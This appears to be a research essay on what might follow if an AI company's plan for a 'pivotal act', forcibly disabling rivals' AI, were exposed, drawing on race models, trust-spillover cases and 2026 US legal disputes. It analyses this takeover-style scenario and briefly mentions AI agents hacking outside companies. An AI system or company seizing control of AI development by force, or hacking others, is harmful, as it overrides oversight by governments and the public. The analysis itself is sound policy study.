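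A mistaken belief about a rival can start a race too. *Are you really in a race?* recounts that in November 1957 an official American report claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Belief in this "missile gap" led the United States to rush to develop and stockpile its own. In June 1961, a secret intelligence estimate found that observers had seen only four Soviet long-range missiles. Similarly, a company that has no plan for a pivotal act could set off a race if others believed it had one.

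### Rivals who would race anyway

The history of OpenAI also supports the main counterargument, that developers have many other reasons to race and a known plan would add little. Altman had concluded by 2015 that nobody could stop AI. In trust dilemma terms, he already put the chance of restraint close to zero, so a leaked plan could not have lowered it much.

Money is one of those reasons. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The 2023 deal entitled it to returns of up to $60 billion initially, with the limit rising later. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and expert witness for Musk, testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, ABC News reported. A company that believes this has a reason to hurry even if it thinks its competitors are harmless.

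National rivalry is another reason to race. In July 2017, Musk forwarded an article about China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, commenting that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work and that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and suggested a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and eventually to a government project. In 2024, as Katzke and Futerman note, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Musk, Brockman and the commission were not responding to a plan for a pivotal act.

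*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game in which players act as governments and technology companies. Races generally emerged between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. When countries raced, the losing side often used military force to keep the winner from deploying its AI. Deception was common even when players agreed to slow down. These findings are the impressions of three people who ran the game, so they can't show how often real companies would behave this way. The game also did not compare rivals who knew of a plan with rivals who did not.

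The counterargument is strongest if racing is a yes-or-no choice. But companies competing for profit can usually accept second place, because the runner-up still has customers, unless they expect the winner to shut them down. In the forum model, if a known plan lowers the value of losing to a friendly AI from 0.5 to −0.5, the chance that the other developer will hold back must be 3/5, rather than 1/3, before each developer will hold back itself. A company that was racing for profit, but would have stopped once the danger became obvious, might now continue.

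Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who ran the simulations, came to a similar view about states. They now think an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments is critical to a good outcome. They also became more willing to accept China winning a race if such an agreement was in place. Rivals who learned of a plan for a pivotal act would know that they could not count on keeping their autonomy.

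A known plan could also make warnings less effective. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing labs that each receive private evidence of danger and decide whether to share it. If a lab suspects that its rival is exaggerating a risk to gain an advantage, the two may fail to act together even when the evidence is good. A company known to want its competitors shut down would have an obvious motive to exaggerate, so its competitors might ignore a warning that would otherwise have made them stop.

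How much a known plan adds to the race therefore depends on how close developers are to holding back when it comes out. In 2015 Altman saw almost no chance that they would, but by September 2026 leading AI executives had agreed on the need to slow down. An exposed plan could prevent a slowdown if these executives would hold back once they trusted each other to do the same, but it would change little about the race between them if they would keep going until a government made them stop.

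## Whether the blame spreads to other safety researchers and groups

If a company's plan for a pivotal act became public, outsiders might also stop trusting people and groups that had no part in it, such as university researchers, campaign groups and other companies that take safety seriously. The cooperative route depends on them to help write the rules, check that companies follow them and persuade governments that the danger is real. Nobody has measured this kind of spillover in AI, and the best measurements come from public health.

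### The sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In early 2011, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted to compare DNA from the children living there with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. A Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, ran a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover. He hired health workers who knew nothing about the spying, and the Pakistani health authorities had not agreed to it. In July, two months after US forces killed bin Laden, The Guardian revealed the ruse.

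The Pakistani Taliban had long claimed that vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. Now they could point to a vaccination campaign that had been a cover for something else, and they told parents that polio workers might be spies.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) used a household survey by Pakistan's statistics office to estimate the damage. The main sample was 18,795 children in 115 districts, born between January 2010 and July 2012. Because parents often misremember, the study counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on a vaccination card.

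They then used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared children born after the news broke with children old enough that their parents had probably already decided about vaccination, and checked whether the change was larger in districts where Islamist parties had won more votes in 2008. Parents in those districts were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's claims. The method removes fixed differences between districts and anything that changed equally across the country.

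Vaccination fell much more where Islamist parties were popular. For each additional standard deviation of support, the share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points. The average share was 42%. First doses of the measles vaccine and of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus each fell by 5.4 points. These are falls of 12–20% relative to the averages. Districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support saw a fall of 23–39% relative to those at the 10th. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination rates stayed stable where support was low.

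Parents blamed much more than the one deceptive campaign. Afridi's team had given hepatitis B vaccines in one city, but parents elsewhere refused other vaccines from other health workers. In the affected districts, they also became less likely to take a sick child to a formally trained doctor. Vaccination rates for polio and the combined vaccine fell about three percentage points more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccines would sterilise girls. The number of vaccination drives changed similarly across districts, so parents' refusals probably explain most of the fall.

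Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was also associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, roughly doubling the average. This estimate is less reliable because it uses only four years of data and treats all of 2011 as after the revelation, which came in July.

The study does not measure how far vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole, because its method excludes any fall that all districts shared. It also leaves out the tribal areas where the Taliban banned many vaccination drives. And it cannot fully separate the effect of the news from that of the propaganda. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found larger falls where fewer people used or trusted mainstream media, which had covered the ruse widely. This suggests that the propaganda mattered a great deal, but their data on media habits came from 2013, when the events might already have changed whom people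 trusted.

Bayes' rule helps explain why the same news had such uneven effects. Suppose that parents would be five times as likely to hear of such a ruse if vaccinators really were part of a conspiracy. A parent who gave the conspiracy a 2% chance beforehand should now give it about 9%, and will probably still vaccinate. A parent who gave it 30% should now give it about 68%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how a revelation can leave most people's trust nearly intact and destroy it among people who were already suspicious.

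Some of the trust returned. The fall in vaccination was smaller among children born after mid-2012, around when vaccinators began to work with local religious leaders and carry religious texts that endorsed vaccines. The danger to health workers lasted longer. Attackers killed seventy health workers in a campaign of violence that began in July 2012, and *Collateral damage from violent incidents* reports substantial increases in deaths and injuries among Pakistan's polio workers after the ruse.

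Blame has spread in a similar way in medicine. In 2000, The Washington Post revealed that Pfizer had tested a drug on Muslim children in Nigeria. *We are not guinea pigs* (2021) compares Muslim and non-Muslim mothers there and finds that Muslim mothers then had fewer of their children vaccinated against tuberculosis, polio, measles and other diseases, although Pfizer's trial was not part of routine vaccination. In the United States, other researchers found that Black men living near Tuskegee used less formal medical care after they learned of the syphilis study there. In both cases, trust fell among people who identified with the victims.

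Blame for a pivotal act could spread further than blame for the CIA's vaccination ruse. The CIA did not share the goal of real vaccinators, so they could truthfully say that it was not one of them. A company planning a pivotal act would be pursuing the same goal as other safety researchers, and might have trained or funded some of them. But other experts can often check a safety researcher's results, whereas parents in Pakistan had to take a stranger's word about a vaccine. Blame should therefore do the most harm to advice that outsiders have to take on trust, such as a company's private warning that its newest model is dangerous.

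### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw it, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found him with kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning". Prosecutors say he used the document to call for killing AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses in it. California prosecutors also charged him with attempted murder. He has not been convicted.

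His stated reason was the risk of human extinction from AI, which also worries many safety researchers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he wrote of humanity's "impending extinction". KRDO, a Colorado television station, reports that he had also talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accused of killing the head of a health insurance company in 2024.

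His known links to campaign groups were slight. PauseAI, which wants to halt work on the most advanced AI, said that he had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though the group had flagged one as "ambiguous", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). In December 2025, he posted that "it's time to actually act". *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he also joined the forum of Stop AI, a separate protest group, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after the group told him that it would.

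It is not certain that the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. His mental health may also matter. *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that new details about it emerged at a hearing in July.

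Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, condemned the attack the same day. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and is PauseAI's largest funder. PauseAI and Stop AI also quickly condemned the attack and said that the suspect had never been a member.

Some people blamed them anyway. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the AI Panic newsletter, told Goldman that when people like Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if someone takes extreme action. She accepted that Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, had never advocated violence, but thought apocalyptic talk could radicalise anxious young followers even without calling for it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against lumping groups that want regulation together with people who want to destroy technology.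 He thought ignoring public concerns about AI could itself breed extremism.

Stop AI was in a weaker position than PauseAI. In November 2025, OpenAI had told its staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him that year. PauseAI could say it had expelled both of Stop AI's founders much earlier, because they wanted to break the law in protests. A group will be more convincing when it condemns a tactic if it publicly rejected that tactic before anyone used it. The same goes for safety researchers who, like Critch, have already argued against pivotal acts.

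Federal prosecutors said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the attacker meant to change public policy or coerce officials. In their statement announcing the charges, they threatened him and anyone else who used violence, but did not accuse any safety group.

There is little sign of lasting damage, but nobody seems to have published a poll comparing trust in safety groups before and after the attack. Five months later, the heads of several leading AI companies were calling for slower development. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Fear of AI can grow while trust in the people who warn about it falls, so this evidence shows only that the attack did not discredit the concern itself.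 The Philadelphia Inquirer also notes that public pessimism about AI rests mostly on more immediate worries, such as jobs and relationships. The reputation of groups that warn about extinction may therefore have little effect on that pessimism.

An attack by one young man is also weak evidence of what would happen after a company's plan was exposed. PauseAI could point out that he had ignored its rules and held no position in the group. A company's executives would have approved the plan, its staff would have worked on it, and investors and charities who care about safety might have funded it. Former colleagues at other organisations would have to explain what they knew. The company would also have the means to succeed, whereas nobody thought the man's attack with a bottle of petrol could stop AI development.

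### When extremists make moderates look reasonable

Extreme behaviour by one part of a movement can also help the rest of it. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about one group within a movement and then about a second, moderate group. The researchers varied whether the first group's tactics were peaceful or radical and whether its aims were moderate or radical, but kept the description of the second group the same.

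One experiment was about animal rights. In the radical version, activists blocked traffic, covered meat trucks in blood and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. The other was about climate change, and in its radical version activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The table gives participants' average ratings of the moderate group.

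| Rating of the moderate group | Other group used peaceful tactics | Other group used radical tactics | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support | 5.01 | 5.25 | 0.14 |
| Animal rights: identification | 4.09 | 4.44 | 0.19 |
| Climate: support | 69.3 | 73.2 | 0.14 |
| Climate: identification | 53.8 | 59.0 | 0.17 |
| Climate: willingness to act for the group | 48.9 | 53.1 | 0.13 |

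These effects are statistically reliable but small, and the radicals lost more than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the moderates' gain. Support for the wider cause did not change. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) likewise reports six experiments in which more extreme protests lowered support for the movement that used them.

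Simpson and colleagues think participants identified more with the moderates because a group that lobbies and holds peaceful demonstrations seems less radical next to people throwing stones. If a company's plan for a pivotal act were exposed, a rival that supported a treaty might look sensible by comparison. Critch's pivotal process might benefit in the same way.

The contrast came almost entirely from the radicals' tactics rather than their aims. Radical aims had no significant effect on the moderate group in the climate experiment. In the animal rights experiment, they affected only how much people identified with the moderate group and how widely they thought others supported its aims. A failed attempt at a pivotal act would clearly count as a radical tactic. A leaked plan is harder to classify, because it describes extreme tactics that nobody has yet used. It might produce less of a contrast,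 though it could still frighten people.

The experiments' design also favoured the moderates. Participants knew from the start that the two groups were separate. They also read about them in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge makes a contrast more likely. The researchers write that the effect could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade the public that the groups are really one or work closely together. The Taliban did this in Pakistan when they persuaded parents that ordinary vaccinators belonged to the same conspiracy as the CIA.

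Opponents could point to many connections within AI safety, because researchers move between companies, nonprofits and government institutes, and many share funders and friends. A treaty campaigner who had never worked for the company at fault could benefit from looking moderate by comparison, but someone who had left it the year before probably would not. The field also needs more than public support. A government deciding whether to let a company's former staff inspect its rivals will care more about their loyalties than about how moderate they seem.

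### The removal of OpenAI's chief executive

The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 is the nearest thing to a failed drastic move inside a leading AI company. A few people suddenly tried to change who controlled the most advanced AI, and many observers assumed they did it for safety. It was not a pivotal act, because the board acted within its legal powers and threatened no other company.

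On 17 November, the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and gave no examples. The four directors responsible were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Toner and McCauley had connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. Commentators soon offered their own explanations for the board's decision. The investor Vinod Khosla, for example, blamed the directors' belief in effective altruism.

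By 20 November, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. They wrote that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed too. Employees also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares at a high price. Altman was back within five days of his removal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

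Most later evidence suggests that the directors dismissed Altman mainly because they did not trust him. Emmett Shear, whom the board had appointed interim chief executive, said during the crisis that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI had commissioned the review, so it was not fully independent, but people on the other side of the dispute gave similar accounts.

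In a May 2024 interview, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, which had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of his material had come from Mira Murati, the company's chief technology officer, and he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year.

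Safety still played some part. Toner also said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and a misinformed board could not do its job of keeping AI safe. But the directors had not discovered a dangerous model and rushed to stop it, as some people had imagined. Sutskever also testified that during the crisis the board had discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Someone who already suspected safety advocates of wanting control could easily have taken that as confirmation.

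Inside OpenAI, people who put safety first did lose influence. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on aligning superintelligent AI, left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The failed dismissal probably contributed, since it led to the removal of two directors and left Sutskever in a difficult position. But disputes over computing power and commercial pressure might have led to the same result without it.

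Outside the company, the damage was much less obvious. In April 2024, the US government put Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, in charge of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. At least some officials, then, did not think the crisis had discredited the field.

The board's silence seems to have made the blame worse. Because the board did not clearly explain what Altman had done, people judged the directors by their associations, and safety researchers who had known nothing of the decision had to answer for it. A company whose plan for a pivotal act was exposed would face the same problem, since its lawyers would probably advise it to say as little as possible.

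### The campaign against effective altruism

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was effective altruism's best-known supporter until FTX collapsed in 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. The scandal badly damaged the movement, which had been growing steadily, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Most of its members had nothing to do with FTX, but Bankman-Fried had said that he was making money in order to give it away, so many people saw his crimes as a product of the movement's ideas. A company that broke the law to save humanity would invite the same conclusion about AI safety.

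In September 2026, the Trump administration attacked effective altruism, although no new misconduct by the movement had come to light. AI agents had hacked outside companies, and several AI leaders had responded by calling for slower development. President Trump called fears of AI a hoax. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a senior department official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. The administration mainly argued that the movement's ideas would make America fall behind China.

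Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that a week later, a memo against effective altruism by a political adviser to Trump was circulating in the White House. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and of having built an "AI-doom pipeline". The memo lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the movement's founders, and calls his family and professional ties to it "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also brought up Bankman-Fried, four years after FTX collapsed, but did not connect him to the other complaints.

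Amodei has said repeatedly that he is not an effective altruist, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has said that she does not identify with the term, but they were still targeted. The choice of target also had little to do with who had asked for a slowdown, because Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had done so too. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. The administration had also already clashed with Anthropic that year. Effective altruism is also easy to attack because 70% of its members leaned left in a 2024 survey, and some take up causes that sound odd to most people, such as the welfare of shrimp.

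The campaign has not obviously worked. Forlini writes that opposition to AI seems to have grown since it began. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November that the movement was "on an up right now" and that he thought the attacks had made people curious. He has an interest in saying so, though he could point to attendance at a conference in New York. The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped to launch the movement, makes a similar case in his reply to the administration. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026) cites a finding from The Economist that most people who know the movement's principles support it. That group probably includes many people who learned about the movement because they already liked it.

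Opponents can attack safety advocates even when there has been no misconduct, and people like the memo's author already have little trust in them, so exposure of a real plan would not reduce that trust much. It would have more effect on people who do not yet have a strong opinion. At present they hear that safety advocates are a strange sect that wants to control everyone else's technology, and many of them can dismiss this as politics. If a company with ties to the movement turned out to have planned an attack on its competitors, the accusation would be partly true, and opponents would already have a list of the people and organisations connected to that company.

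## How governments might respond at home

If a company were caught planning a pivotal act, a government could prosecute its executives, seize its computers, cancel its contracts or pass new laws. Most leading Western AI companies are American, so US law matters most, and it already gives officials several ways to act.

### US powers and their limits

| Power | What the government could do | Main limit |
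|---|---|---|
| Computer crime and conspiracy law | Prosecute people who attack computers, try to, or agree to | An idea alone is not a crime |
| Search warrants and forfeiture | Take evidence, and keep equipment used in a crime | A judge must approve, and the property must be linked to the crime |
| Defense Production Act | Make a company put government orders first | Congress wrote it for factories, and its reach over AI is unclear |
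| Procurement law | Exclude a company from government work | The company can still develop AI and sell it elsewhere |
| Consumer protection law | Demand documents and testimony, then sue | It covers unfair or deceptive business practices, not risks to humanity as such |
| New legislation | License, limit or ban AI development | Congress must agree, and cannot make past conduct a crime |

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a federal crime to break into or deliberately damage almost any computer connected to the internet. Deliberate damage can bring up to ten years in prison for a first offence, or life if the attacker knowingly or recklessly causes a death. The Act also covers attempts and conspiracies. Under the general federal conspiracy law, prosecutors must show that at least two people agreed to commit a crime and that one of them took some step towards it, even one as ordinary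 as renting a server.

An employee's memo about melting chip factories is not a crime. But if three executives agree to attack a rival and one of them buys information about its network, they have probably committed a crime. Prosecutors would find it harder to convict executives who had agreed to attack only if they built AGI, because they could say they had never really decided to attack. The media campaigns that Critch counted as a kind of force would mostly be legal, since the First Amendment protects people who lobby against their competitors.

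The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised work by US intelligence agencies. A company that wanted to disable a foreign project might therefore seek the government's approval and avoid punishment at home, though it would then be taking part in an act by the state.

Taking over a company is harder than prosecuting its executives. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Defense Production Act of 1950 does give the president some authority over private companies, mainly to put government orders ahead of other customers'. Nobody has established whether officials could use it to make a company retrain an AI or hand over control of one. In an emergency, they might act before the courts decided.

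### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government took severe action against an AI company over two contract clauses. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the military used the models. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two limits.

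On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were inconsistent, because the second implied that the military needed a product he was also threatening to treat as too dangerous to use.

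Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Some agencies cut off access the same day. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. The judge, Rita Lin, blocked the measures on 26 March, almost four weeks after they began. A company only a few months ahead of its rivals could lose much of that lead in that time, even if it later won in court.

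Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so two courts reviewed his decision. On 27 August, Lin struck down the designation under the older law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic did not fit that definition, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for publicly criticising official policy. The government had also behaved as if it did not believe its own warnings. A day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

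On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a broader law from 2018. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to worry about AI models shutting down unexpectedly during military operations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that a supplier can be a risk under this law without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

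On that reading, a company planning a pivotal act could not defend itself by saying it wanted to save humanity. Even the dissenting judge's narrower reading might not protect it. She thought the law covered only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". A secret plan to disable other companies' AI would be neither honest nor upfront. If the military depended on those companies' models, an attack on the models would also be an attack on military systems.

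On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

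Hegseth's side also had a serious argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank close to the administration, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. That uncertainty would be much greater if the supplier had secretly planned to decide on everyone's behalf who could have powerful AI.

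The dispute is a useful comparison because the provocation was mild. Anthropic stated its limits openly, attacked nobody and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, yet the government still tried to cut it off from every military contractor. But the case also suggests that dependence on a company can restrain a government, or at least divide it. In September, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration did not fully agree about Anthropic. Officials might be similarly divided over a company that had planned a pivotal act, since they would also value the AI that made the plan possible.

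### The subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The FTC demanded documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to a source cited in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). It also plans to make senior executives testify about their companies' products. An FTC spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law.

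None of these accounts says that the subpoenas concern cooperation between companies to slow AI. The administration dealt with that subject separately, after AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less, so the companies had reason to ask. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration saw the request as an attempt by large companies to protect themselves from competition. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time.

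An exposed plan would make that suspicion much harder to answer. American companies can agree on a slowdown only if officials believe the companies want safety more than market power. If one company had planned to destroy its competitors' hardware, Ferguson could say that it had wanted to eliminate competition all along. He would have good reason to refuse the other companies an exemption too, or at least to demand that the government supervise any agreement.

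Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The FTC has not accused METR of anything and may simply want evidence it holds. Still, responding to an investigation can be a much greater financial burden for a small organisation than for a large company. If a company's plan for a pivotal act came out, investigators would have an obvious reason to question everyone who had tested its models, funded it or advised it.

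### Make Sunsets and Mexico

A tiny American start-up called Make Sunsets provoked a government response in a different field, solar geoengineering. This means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, usually with particles high in the atmosphere. In April 2022, its co-founder Luke Iseman released two balloons from Baja California in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms reflective particles. He had not asked the Mexican government for permission. The balloons had no monitoring equipment, so he could not know whether they had released the gas at the right height. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate.

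In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported the launches by Make Sunsets. On 13 January 2023, Mexico's environment ministry announced that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments in the country. It objected that the company had acted without notice or consent, and cited the lack of international rules to supervise such work. The company stopped its launches in Mexico and released more balloons in Nevada the following month.

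The announcement was a statement of policy, and Mexico does not appear to have turned it into a specific law or prosecuted Iseman. The government responded to one company's behaviour by announcing a rule for everyone, including scientists who had nothing to do with him. When the launches came to light, Shuchi Talati, a specialist in geoengineering governance, had warned that they could reduce funding and government support for responsible research.

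There is little evidence that this happened on a large scale. Harvard University ended a planned experiment with reflective particles in 2024, but the project had already stalled in 2021, when Indigenous and environmental groups opposed a test flight in Sweden. Also in 2024, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a University of Washington team from spraying sea salt to study cloud brightening, mainly because the team had not told the city enough in advance. Tennessee and Florida have since banned geoengineering, but many supporters of those bans were worried about "chemtrails", a conspiracy theory about aircraft trails that is much older than Make Sunsets. In 2025, a British government agency announced about £57 million of research funding, some of it for small outdoor experiments. Make Sunsets may have increased suspicion, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes.

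In some ways, Iseman resembles someone attempting a pivotal act. He believed that the world was failing to deal with a disaster, decided for himself what to do about it, and did not ask the people affected. But he did not attack anyone's property or try to hide what he had done. An AI company that had tried to disable its rivals would seem much more threatening.

Mexico also had much less to lose from a ban. It had no geoengineering industry to protect, and no rival country was racing it to build one. With a similar ban on advanced AI, the United States would lose some of its most valuable companies, and many officials believe the ban would let China take the lead. A general ban would therefore be harder for AI than the Mexican case suggests.

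### Who a crackdown would hit

A government could punish the company that made the plan, restrict AI safety campaigners and researchers, or regulate every developer. It might combine these responses, but they would have very different effects on the danger from AI.

Punishing the company is the easiest response, because most of the powers already exist and other companies would have little reason to object. Restricting advocates is harder in the United States. Conspiracy law covers people who knowingly joined the plan, but not those who share the company's fears, and the First Amendment protects their right to argue for a pause. Officials can still pressure advocates with investigations and public accusations, as they have in the campaign against effective altruism. In the Anthropic case, 38 people working in the AI industry told Lin that the government's actions would chill professional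 debate about the technology's risks.

A defender of pivotal acts might welcome rules for every developer. A company that tried and failed to stop dangerous AI by force would still get what it wanted if the scandal frightened the government into stopping it by law. Iseman's case was different, because he wanted more geoengineering and Mexico responded by announcing restrictions on it.

There is already a small example of one AI company's conduct leading to a general rule. In October 2026, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, responded to Anthropic's allegedly "fraudulent" use of government systems. Curi reports that it announced that the whole industry must disclose and fix safety incidents immediately. The rule may make AI safer, but a company can report its incidents promptly and keep building at full speed. The administration's wider approach was also fairly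 gentle. On 29 September, AI leaders including Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a pledge at the White House to strengthen their internal controls. The Patriot KEIB AM 1150's *Feds Subpoena AI Firms Over Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes Trump calling the pledge "almost like a constitution".

The opposite worry is that a government removes the most careful developer and lets the rest continue. Suppose, for illustration, that there are four developers, and that in any year the most careful one has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and each of the others has a 4% chance. The table shows the total risk if these chances are independent.

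| Government response | Careful company | Each of the other three | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1% | 4% | 12.4% |
| Closes the careful company | none | 4% | 11.5% |
| Closes it, and the others become less careful | none | 5% | 14.3% |
| Makes a rule that halves every developer's risk | 0.5% | 2% | 6.4% |

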